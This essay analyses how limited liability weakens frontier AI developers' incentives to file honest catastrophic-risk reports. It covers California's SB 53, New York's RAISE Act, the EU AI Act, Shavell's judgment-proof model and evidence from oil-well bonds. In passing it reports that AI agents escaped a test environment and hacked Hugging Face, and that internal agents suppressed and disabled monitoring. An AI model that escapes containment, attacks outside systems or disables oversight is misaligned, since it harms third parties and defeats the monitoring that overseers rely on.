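# Judgment-proof AI developers: how limited liability caps financial incentives for honest risk reports, and whether bonds or personal liability can help

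## AI risk reports and the penalties for false ones

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California and the European Union now require them to report on the danger that their models could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or damage beyond what any one company or insurer could pay for. New York will do the same from January 2027. A company that reports falsely risks a fine, and if its model then hurts people, it risks lawsuits as well. In either case, the company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers and economists call a company *judgment-proof* when it could not pay in full what a court might order. Even a firm with $1 billion is judgment-proof if the claim against it comes to $10 billion.

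A *risk report* is a developer's statement to a regulator, investors or the public of how dangerous its models are and how well it has contained the danger. A typical report describes the tests that staff and outside evaluators ran, the safeguards in place and the risk judged to remain. The tests check whether a model can break into computer networks, escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. Developers wrote such reports before any law required them to. Anthropic writes them under its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI under its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind under its Frontier Safety Framework.

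Most of these reports state their conclusions in words, such as that the risk is "low" or that the model does not reach a stated threshold. Some researchers have proposed that developers state a probability instead, as operators of nuclear plants do for reactor accidents. A number is easier to compare with an insurance premium or a regulator's limit, and it leaves less room for vague reassurance, but it is still hard to prove wrong. If a developer puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand when the true chance is one in a hundred, a catastrophe that would expose the error is still unlikely in any given year.

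### California's SB 53

The law firm Steptoe describes California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as the first state law to impose transparency and reporting duties on large generative AI platforms. The act applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

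*California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or the model's escape from control. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risk from models it uses internally, by default every three months.

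SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The statute's property damage threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum penalty. According to California legislative staff, late changes to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception.

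SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making false statements about risk, but its penalty clause covers only large ones, so some of the companies with the least to lose from a lawsuit are exempt from its civil penalties. A young company with a very capable model and $400 million in revenue would break the law by lying about the danger, but it would owe no civil penalty under SB 53.

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, the update date on its penalty section (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law in releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, a breach that could cost the company millions of dollars in fines, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In September, another group, the Midas Project, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it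 had committed to publishing, including for loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

The largest case so far involves more than SB 53. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and data. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company, which had earlier opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. He alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and seeks civil penalties, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered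 changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants the court to make it give up profits from the practices at issue. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million, because the amount depends on what the company earned. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

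Private groups cannot collect SB 53's penalties, but four of them sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law that same month. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they asked for court orders instead of damages, as the title indicates.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

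New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles California's law, partly by design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and she signed the revisions on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the revisions bring the Act closer to California's law and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. The law firm Davis Polk says developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents. The Attorney General can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to report. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones,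 and says private parties have no right to sue, but its account predates the March revisions. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger penalties. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail, and companies that sign it undertake to send the EU's AI Office a safety and security report on each such model. Only the European Commission enforces these duties. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a Commission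 request. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission the power to fine from 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 covers a wider range of false statements, because it also applies to what a company tells the public.

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and a future one could override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so the state laws are mainly at risk from Congress. A House draft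 from June would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A narrower House bill would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). In December 2026, Smith considered a federal standard still only a possibility and expected the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

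### Why a developer may prefer a low figure

Honestly reporting a high risk can hurt the developer. Its own framework may require it to hold the model back while engineers add safeguards, and its rivals keep releasing theirs. Legislators who want stricter rules can cite the report as evidence. Under a law like the Senate draft, an official could use the report as grounds to block the release. Investors expecting growth may wonder whether the company will be allowed to sell its product, or will be sued for having sold it.

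In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Boone notes that Bonta cites both disclosures against the company in California's complaint, which also accuses it of a lack of transparency. A lawyer at a rival firm could conclude that it is better to publish less. But withholding information carries legal risk too. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the complaint attacks OpenAI for answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and for withholding the full list of incidents it knew about.

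Bonta attributes the failures to a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has yet tested that allegation, but such pressure is plausible across the industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), written by an employee of an AI insurance company, finds that developers must compete for market share to survive, which diverts their research spending from safety. None of this proves that any particular report is false, but a regulator who reads "low risk" should consider what the developer stood to lose by reporting "high".

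### Lying, not looking and honest error

A report can understate the risk for different reasons. Staff may lie by leaving out known evidence of a higher risk. They may fail to look properly, by skipping the test that would have produced the evidence or running it half-heartedly, and then truthfully report that they found nothing. Or they may look hard, with the best methods available, and still reach the wrong answer.

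A fine for false statements applies most directly to lying. To win, the Attorney General must prove that the statement was false or misleading, using evidence that may come from test logs or internal messages. SB 53 helps a little by requiring developers to keep, for five years, the unredacted version of any information they redact from published documents for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security.

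Failing to look for risks is harder to penalize than lying about them. SB 53's exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere, so a court could punish a developer that skipped an obvious test. But each developer writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds, so a company that promised few tests can keep its promise by running only those. The incident rules have a similar weakness, because the 15-day period for reporting a critical safety incident starts when the developer discovers it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund alleges that OpenAI took days to discover the Hugging Face attack. A company with worse monitoring might have taken months, and the reporting period would not have started until then. A larger fine for lying could even make matters worse by giving developers a reason to learn less about their risks.

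Fines can't prevent honest errors about risks that nobody yet understands. They can encourage developers to check their reports more carefully, and there is probably room for improvement, since Trout counts overconfidence among the biases common in a young industry full of venture-backed startups. Past some point, though, punishing honest mistakes mostly encourages companies to write vaguely.

### Fines, damages and what a company can pay

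A developer can owe a fine for a false report even if nobody gets hurt. It can separately owe damages if its model harms someone, whether or not the report was honest. Courts have two main rules for deciding who pays damages. Under *strict liability*, the company pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Under a *negligence rule*, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. American accident law relies mostly on negligence but applies strict liability to some cases, such as those involving defective products and abnormally dangerous activities.

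The choice of liability rule affects a developer's incentive to report risks candidly. Under strict liability, the developer owes the same sum whatever its risk report said. Under negligence, a report admitting a high risk can help victims show that the company saw the danger and should have done more, which gives the company another reason to write a reassuring report. In theory, either rule can lead a company to take the right amount of care, meaning that it adds precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. Trout points out that such results assume idealised conditions, including that courts work properly and that the company bears its full liability.

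Liability often falls short of that because of *limited liability*, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested but need not pay its debts. If a court awards $10 billion against a company with $1 billion, the victims cannot collect the rest from the shareholders' personal assets. The rule lets people invest in businesses they do not run, and modern stock markets depend on it. But it also caps the owners' losses, and the economist Steven Shavell showed in the 1980s how that cap weakens their incentive to take care.

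A company considering a false report weighs the *expected penalty*, which is the probability of paying multiplied by the amount. Suppose that understating a risk earns a developer $50 million by bringing a release forward, and that there is a one in ten chance of anyone proving the report false in time to collect. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation then has an expected cost of $100,000. The fine would have to be $500 million to cancel the gain. Now suppose a court could reach only $300 million of the developer's assets. A fine of $500 million and a fine of $50 billion would then have the same expected cost of $30 million, which is still less than the developer gains from the false report.

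The figures are invented, and a large developer may have far more than $300 million to lose and far more than $50 million to gain. This leaves open whether any sum of money can make an honest report more profitable than a false one.

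## Why a penalty larger than a firm's assets adds nothing

In the 1980s, two writers studied how a cap on penalties affects accident prevention in general. J. S. Summers examined how limited assets weaken different liability rules in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983). Shavell built a more general model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), and most later researchers have started from it.

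In Shavell's simplest case, an injurer with $30,000 causes an accident and owes $100,000. The injurer loses no more than if the liability were $30,000, because either amount would take everything. The victims bear the other $70,000, and the injurer has no financial reason to prevent that part of the loss.

### The model

Suppose a firm might harm strangers, who can do nothing to protect themselves, and can make an accident less likely by taking care. Shavell uses four quantities:

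- x is the firm's care, measured by what it costs.
- p(x) is the probability of an accident. It falls as care rises, but each extra dollar of care achieves less than the one before.
- l is the loss if an accident happens.
- y is the firm's assets.

Society bears both the cost of care, x, and the expected loss, p(x)l, so the best level of care minimises x + p(x)l. Shavell calls this the efficient level and writes it x\*. At x\*, one more dollar of care would reduce the expected loss by one dollar, so 1 + p′(x\*)l = 0.

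Under strict liability, a firm that can pay for the whole loss faces the same total cost as society and chooses x\*. A firm whose assets are smaller than the loss pays only y after an accident, so if it cares only about average outcomes, it minimises x + p(x)y. The loss l does not appear in that expression, so doubling the harm or adding a fine on top of the damages does not change how much the firm spends on care. The firm stops spending when another dollar of care would save it less than a dollar. At that point the extra dollar would still prevent l/y dollars of harm, which is about $3.33 for the injurer with $30,000.

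Shavell describes two failures. A firm may take too little care, and it may take up an activity that it should have left alone. His example of the second is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant. The plant could cause billions in losses, but the utility counts only its own $100 million. In the model, a firm goes ahead whenever its benefit exceeds the cost of care plus its expected liability, x + p(x)y, although the project is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)l. Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion expects to gain $4 billion, after all other costs, from a model with a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer counts only $1 billion and releases the model.

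Excessive entry is harder to establish for AI than for the power plant, because Shavell's formula counts only the firm's own benefit. If users gain far more from a model than they pay for it, some releases that the formula treats as excessive would be worthwhile. The argument that limited liability weakens the incentive to take care does not depend on how useful the product is.

### What a larger penalty can still do

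Fines and damages larger than the harm can be useful when the firm can pay them. If courts catch only half of the firms responsible for accidents, doubling the damages restores the incentive to take precautions. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, distinguish the problem of firms escaping liability from judgment-proofness, because no multiplier can make a firm pay more than its assets.

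Courts could also award punitive damages for small accidents to make up for the harm from large ones that a firm cannot pay for. If a firm has $100 billion in assets and its accidents are equally likely to cause $20 billion or $1,000 billion of harm, ordinary damages would cost it $60 billion per accident on average. Punitive damages that took all its assets each time would raise the average to $100 billion, still far below the average harm of $510 billion. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that punitive damages can fully correct the incentive only if the firm's assets are at least as large as the average harm. Punitive damages can also backfire when a firm has some control over how bad an accident gets, because a firm that will lose everything over a small accident has less reason to keep it small.

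### Why a negligence rule does better

Shavell's main result, Proposition 1, compares strict liability with negligence. Under strict liability, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and above a threshold its care rises steadily with its assets. Under negligence, a firm with few assets behaves the same way, ignoring the legal standard and accepting that it will lose what it has if an accident happens. But once its assets reach a certain level, still less than the harm, its care jumps to the efficient level.

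The jump happens because a firm that meets the standard of care owes nothing under a negligence rule, whereas under strict liability care only makes payment less likely. Under negligence, a firm therefore compares the cost of full care, x\*, with the cost of carelessness, which is the lower amount it would spend on care plus the expected loss of its assets. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) gives the break-even point as x\* = x̃ + p(x̃)y, where x̃ is the care the firm would choose if it expected to be liable, p(x̃) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and y is the value of the firm's assets.

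Formulas in Ganuza and Gomez (2003), *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, show how large the difference between strict liability and negligence can be. Suppose an accident would cause $100 million in harm and each halving of its probability costs about $0.69 million. The efficient probability is then 1%. A firm with $50 million in assets lets it rise to 2% under strict liability but keeps it at 1% under negligence. Any firm with more than about $37 million would also keep it at 1% under negligence. A firm with $30 million runs a 3.3% risk under either rule.

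Ganuza and Gomez conclude that a court can get such a firm to take more care by setting a less demanding standard. If the legal standard were a 1.3% risk instead of 1%, the firm with $30 million would find it cheaper to comply than not to, and the risk would fall from 3.3% to 1.3%. Likewise, very demanding rules for a thinly funded AI company could produce less safety than moderate ones. But the right standard depends on each firm's assets, and a company that expected leniency for having few assets would have a reason to keep them low, at least on paper.

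### A precaution worth $10 billion

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause $1,000 billion of harm and the developer has assets of $100 billion. A $5 billion precaution, perhaps a long period of testing before release, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth taking because it would reduce expected harm by $10 billion, which is more than it costs.

Under strict liability, the $5 billion precaution reduces the developer's expected payment by only $1 billion, from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the developer skips it. Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution, taking it reduces the expected payment from $2 billion to zero, so the developer would take it at any cost below $2 billion. This incentive is stronger than under strict liability, but still too weak to justify spending $5 billion. Raising the damages to $10,000 billion would not change any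 of these expected payments.

The advantage of the negligence rule also depends on Summers and Shavell's assumption that a careless firm pays for every accident it causes. In practice, a firm can sometimes escape liability by proving that the accident would have happened even if it had been careful. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) adds this defence to the model. In the example, the precaution would only halve the 2% risk. If the developer could prove which catastrophes would have happened anyway, skipping the precaution would raise its expected payment by only $1 billion, the same as under strict liability.

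| Liability rule | Highest cost at which a firm with $100bn takes the precaution | Assets a firm needs before it spends $5bn |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1bn | $500bn |
| Negligence, careless firm pays for any accident | $2bn | $250bn |
| Negligence, careless firm pays only if care would have prevented the accident | $1bn | $500bn |

How often an AI developer could use this defence depends on how well anyone can reconstruct what went wrong. A company that skipped a test could argue that the test would have missed the problem anyway, and with a new technology, experts might honestly disagree about that.

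### Precautions that limit the damage

In Shavell's model, a firm's precautions reduce the chance of an accident but not its severity. Many real precautions reduce the harm an accident does instead. Lifeboats, for example, save passengers after a shipwreck without making the wreck less likely. An AI developer might similarly limit how many copies of a model can run at once, or keep a reliable way to shut them all down.

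Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that a firm under strict liability takes precautions that reduce the size of the harm either in full or not at all. Every reduction in harm benefits the firm if it will be able to pay for the harm that remains, but saves it nothing if it will be bankrupt anyway. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (2004), a later paper by the same authors, gives an example of a firm with assets of 100 and a 10% chance of an accident. If the firm drops a precaution and the harm rises from 120 to 240, the expected harm doubles from 12 to 24, but the firm's expected liability stays at 10.

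In the AI example, suppose that a shutdown system would cut the harm from $1,000 billion to $500 billion but leave its probability at 2%. The system would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, as much as the testing did. But a developer with $100 billion would lose everything if the harm occurred, with or without the system, so under strict liability it would pay nothing for it. A negligence rule helps more. If the law required the system, a developer without it would expect to lose $2 billion, and so would install it if it cost less than that. The causation defence would not change this, because the extra $500 billion of harm would still bankrupt the developer.

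Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that a firm may spend nothing on limiting the harm from accidents and more than the efficient amount on preventing them, because every accident would then cost it all its assets. A firm may prefer this even if it could have paid for the harm after taking both kinds of precaution. An outsider who looked only at its accident prevention might think it unusually careful.

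### Paying for care out of the assets at stake

Shavell treats care as effort, which does not use up the firm's money. But most corporate safety measures cost money, and a firm that spends a dollar on safety has one dollar less to lose in court. T. R. Beard showed in 1990 that this can lead a judgment-proof firm to take too much care instead of too little. Miceli and Segerson explain that if the probability of an accident is p(x), the dollar reduces the firm's expected liability by p(x) dollars, so its net cost to the firm is only 1 − p(x). Victims bear the difference through lower compensation. Friehe and Tabbach (2014), in *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care*, find that spending on safety can exceed the efficient level under both negligence and strict liability.

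For rare catastrophes this discount is tiny. At a 1% risk, a dollar spent on safety costs the firm 99 cents. In the example, the discount raises the most that the developer would pay for the testing under strict liability from $1 billion to about $1.01 billion. Miceli and Segerson's equations also imply that a firm overspends only if the assets left after paying for care exceed a share 1 − p(x\*) of the harm, which is 99% at a 1% risk. Overspending is therefore a realistic worry for firms that could almost pay for their accidents, but not for a developer with a tenth of what it might owe.

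### Risk aversion

A risk-averse firm would rather pay $10,000 for certain than face a 10% chance of losing $100,000. It therefore takes more care than its expected penalty alone justifies. It may also want liability insurance, though Shavell finds that firms with few assets may still not buy it. His Proposition 1 also holds for risk-averse firms, because they cannot lose more than they have. The developer would buy the $5 billion precaution under strict liability only if it valued a one-point cut in its chance of ruin at five times the expected saving or more.

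Shareholders with stakes in many companies have little reason to worry much about one of them failing. Founders and employees with most of their wealth in the company might worry more, if they control its decisions. Risk aversion can also change which liability rule works better. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care takes effort instead of money, risk aversion helps make firms more careful under negligence. He also finds that when care costs money, firms take more of it under strict liability, even without risk aversion.

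### Courts that misjudge care

A negligence rule works only if courts can tell careful firms from careless ones. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example with a loss of 100. Without care, the probability of an accident is 15%. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers it to 10%, while high care costs 5 and lowers it to 9%. Moderate care is best for society because its total cost is 13, compared with 15 for no care and 14 for high care. Suppose courts misjudge care by one level 33% of the time and by two levels 5% of the time. A firm able to pay the full 100 then chooses high care, because moderate care leaves too great a risk that a court will wrongly find it negligent.

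That firm overspends because it has enough to lose. The same errors push a firm with limited assets toward spending too little. If courts made no mistakes, a firm in this example would take moderate care once it had assets of 20, since carelessness would cost it 15% of 20, or 3. With the mistakes, it would need 50, because a careless firm sometimes escapes liability and a careful one sometimes pays. Under strict liability, it would need 60. The errors therefore remove most of the negligence rule's advantage over strict liability.

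Shavell suggests that errors about how much care to require may matter especially for firms using new technology. Research is particularly hard to judge because a court has to decide whether an investigation looked promising enough, at the time, to justify its cost. If a company believes that no court will learn it had a chance to reduce some risk, it may let the chance pass. Shavell adds that starting to investigate can create evidence that the opportunity existed. An AI developer that runs a preliminary test for dangerous behaviour and then stops has left a record it would have avoided by never testing.

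### How well the model fits a large company

The firm in Shavell's model knows how large the harm would be and how much each precaution reduces the risk. No AI developer knows either of these for a catastrophe, but its losses are still capped at its assets. A developer with $100 billion would lose all of it whether the harm was $200 billion or $5 trillion, so liability gives it no reason to find out which estimate is right. For anyone relying on its risk reports, that may be worse than the lack of precautions.

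In the model, the firm's assets are also fixed. Real companies can reduce theirs by paying out profits or moving property into a separate holding company, which Shavell says makes the problem worse. A catastrophe might also destroy much of a developer's value before any court ruled, as customers left and governments shut down its models. That prospect gives the developer a reason to take care even without a lawsuit, but its owners still cannot lose more than the company was worth.

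The assumption that only strangers suffer is less realistic, at least for the worst cases. A catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity would probably kill some of the developer's staff and owners, so they have a personal reason to prevent it regardless of the company's assets. Still, if they weigh only the danger to themselves and their families, they ignore nearly all of the harm.

A large company avoids the judgment-proof problem only for harms it can pay for. Shavell applies this problem to "even large corporate enterprises", whose fires, explosions or toxic products might injure many people at once. He expects the problem to be worst for precautions that matter only in extreme accidents, such as an extra concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. A large AI developer has good financial reasons to prevent a data leak, which it could pay for, but much weaker ones to build a safeguard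 useful only in a catastrophe. Since catastrophes are rare, a regulator who judges the company by its past accidents will mostly see the kind it had good reason to prevent.

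## Evidence that firms with little to lose take more risk

Economists have tested Shavell's model in manufacturing, oil drilling and water pollution, where only some firms could pay for the damage they caused. They cannot test it on AI catastrophes, because none has happened.

### Moving dangerous work into small companies

A worker exposed to a toxic substance may fall ill decades later, when the employer may have closed or paid out its profits. A large manufacturer therefore has a reason to hand the most dangerous stage of production to a small, separate company that may have nothing left when the claims arrive. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for signs of such splits in the rate at which small firms entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980. Liability rules changed in the early 1970s in ways that made splitting more attractive, and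 they link this change to a substantial shift in how quickly small corporations entered risky sectors.

Small firms might have multiplied in those sectors for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Federal regulation of workplace safety expanded in the early 1970s, and a small supplier can be cheaper because of lower wages or special skills, for example. Counts of new firms also don't measure whether their workers were in more danger than before.

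When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it, which means sealing the hole so that nothing leaks into groundwater or the air. An *orphan well* is an unplugged well whose operator has gone out of business or vanished. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) find that low-revenue wells change hands especially often and tend to go to low-revenue firms. They tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). About 8% of wells changed operators in a typical year. Among wells that no longer produced anything, those that changed operators were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later than those that had not.

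The industry's innocent explanation is that small operators specialise in running old wells cheaply. In Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage accepts that the pattern of sales fits both accounts. Wells that went to small firms were also more likely to keep producing, as one would expect of specialists. But skill at running old wells doesn't explain why wells that no longer produce stay unplugged. The researchers controlled for factors including each well's age, depth and production history, though sellers may still know about problems that aren't in any database.

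### Texas makes its oil producers post bonds

Texas provides stronger evidence because the state changed what small producers stood to lose. A law passed in June 2001 required oil and gas producers, from March 2002, to obtain a bond that guaranteed money for the clean-up if they failed. Premiums depended on a producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), so a poor firm with a bad record paid more.

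*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used state records to see what happened next. Four in five of these firms took in less than about $1.05 million a year, and the poorest fifth took in less than $27,000. The paper's *Online Appendix* gives a rough estimate of $120,000 for the damage from one orphan well, mostly from the risk to groundwater. That is more than four years' revenue for a firm in the poorest fifth.

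Many of the smallest producers left the industry when the bond requirement reached them, while the largest hardly reacted:

| Size of producer | Share leaving, year before the rule | Share leaving, year the rule took effect | Share leaving, year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
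| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The low figures for the following year suggest that some of these firms would soon have left anyway. The small producers that stayed cut their output by about 5%. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

Departing firms left behind about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by almost a quarter, and the decline was among small drillers. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by about two-thirds per active drilling rig.

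Other things changed in those years too, including the price of oil. To separate their effects from the bond's, Boomhower relied on the rule's staggered timing. It reached each firm only when the firm renewed its annual licence, in a month that the state had assigned long before. In September 2002, some producers had bonds and similar ones did not yet need them. A change in the oil price would have affected both groups, but output fell at the small firms that had just come under the rule. In other years, renewing a licence made no measurable difference. Boomhower also compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which saw no similar jump in departures.

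The environmental results are less certain because most compare Texas before and after the law. Using Louisiana as a benchmark reduces the estimated fall in blowouts from 66% to 51%. Half of the blowout records lack the permit number needed to link them reliably to a company, so Boomhower could not show that small drillers accounted for the fall. The figures for orphan wells compare firms that left before they needed a bond with firms that had obtained one, and the second group was probably more responsible to begin with. The bond improved conduct partly by making firms more careful and partly by driving out careless ones, but it is hard to tell how much each effect contributed.

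Texas still had roughly 8,300 orphan wells, according to *A Republican effort to set deadlines to plug orphan wells in Texas* (2025), by The Texas Tribune. In 2024 the state plugged a little over a thousand of them, which cost taxpayers $34 million.

### Polluters close to bankruptcy

A firm can also have little to lose because it is failing. In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) studied about 350 American companies that went bankrupt and held permits to release pollutants into public waters. Ohlrogge matched each of their facilities with five similar ones whose owners did not go bankrupt. Violations of permit limits followed the same trend in both groups until about four years before the bankruptcy. The failing firms then exceeded their limits increasingly often, eventually about 50% more than before. Their releases of at least double the limit rose by about 75% in the last two years before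 bankruptcy.

Once these firms filed for bankruptcy, their violations quickly fell back to the earlier level, and stayed there in the firms that survived. This makes it less likely that the violations rose because bad managers were both ruining the companies and ignoring their permits. Ohlrogge also checked whether lower output, supervision by a judge or tougher enforcement was the main cause of this drop, and concluded that none was.

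A firm near bankruptcy has little to lose, but it is also short of cash, so it may want to repair its filters and be unable to borrow the money. Bankruptcy eases both problems by giving the firm access to new loans and often transferring ownership to creditors who still have something at stake. Ohlrogge finds that compliance fell most in the firms with the least capital and the least cash. After bankruptcy, only the link between a shortage of cash and the size of the recovery was statistically significant. So part of the 50% increase, perhaps a large part, comes from firms that could not afford to take care, which is a different problem from the one in Shavell's model.

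A court ruling on Apex Oil makes it easier to isolate the effect of liability. Until then, a company could often use bankruptcy to escape orders to clean up land it had polluted. In July 2008, a federal court in Illinois held that Apex still had to clean up a site it had contaminated before its bankruptcy in the 1980s, and an appeals court upheld the decision. In another study, described in NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy*, Ohlrogge found that companies operating only in that court's region, the Seventh Circuit, cut their on-site releases of toxic chemicals by 12% to 30%. Many of their lenders, who now stood to lose money over a clean-up, added stricter conditions on toxic waste to their loans.

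Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in 563 public companies across the country in *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*. Heavy polluters with a higher risk of default than others in their industry saw their share and bond prices fall after the ruling. They then did more to prevent pollution, and their emissions of the chemicals covered by the ruling fell. Companies with a lower risk of default did not change their emissions. Releases of chemicals outside the ruling stayed the same, so a general clean-up does not explain the drop.

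The economist Laura Starks questioned the use of a national sample, since the ruling formally bound only courts in the Seventh Circuit, where Ohlrogge had 55 firms to study. Chen and colleagues reply that federal agencies soon used the precedent elsewhere. The ruling also came weeks before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, which hit weak companies hardest, but a slump should have reduced all their emissions, not just those they could no longer escape paying for. Ohlrogge notes that Akey and Appel found the opposite change after a Supreme Court ruling protected parent companies from some environmental claims.

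Some studies find no effect. Ohlrogge cites a 1989 study in which nuclear plants did not commit more safety violations as their credit ratings worsened. The law required those plants to carry a lot of insurance, priced according to risk, so they may not have been good examples of firms with little to lose. One study of airlines linked low profits to safety violations, while another found no connection. But profit is a poor measure of whether a firm could pay for an accident, since a company can lose money for years and still have substantial assets.

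### How far this applies to AI developers

Unlike a Texan with two old wells, a frontier AI developer has billions of dollars and expects to be in business next year, but it can be just as unable to pay for the harm it might do. A developer with $100 billion could cover a tenth of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe, about the same share that a driller with $12,000 could cover for one orphan well.

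Large AI developers resemble these firms only when the harm is catastrophic. The small drillers could not pay for ordinary accidents, and Ohlrogge's failing companies might not have paid even a modest fine. For everyday harms, a large AI developer is more like the large Texan producers, whose violations barely changed when the bond requirement took effect because they already expected to pay for the damage they caused. The field studies therefore give no reason to expect a rich developer to be careless in general.

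The oil wells are a good match for AI in one way, because a leak, like an AI catastrophe, would mostly hurt people who aren't the firm's customers. A driller's customers don't drink the groundwater beneath its wells, so they have little reason to punish it for a leak. Trout argues that market pressure does much less to prevent accidents that hurt outsiders than accidents that hurt a product's buyers.

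The Texas remedy would be harder to apply to AI. Boomhower's data include more than 11,000 rule violations, so a company selling bonds had some basis for telling safe drillers from dangerous ones. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. When small drillers left, their wells went to larger firms that could pay for the damage they caused. There may be no such firm to replace an AI developer, because even the largest companies in the world could not pay for the worst cases.

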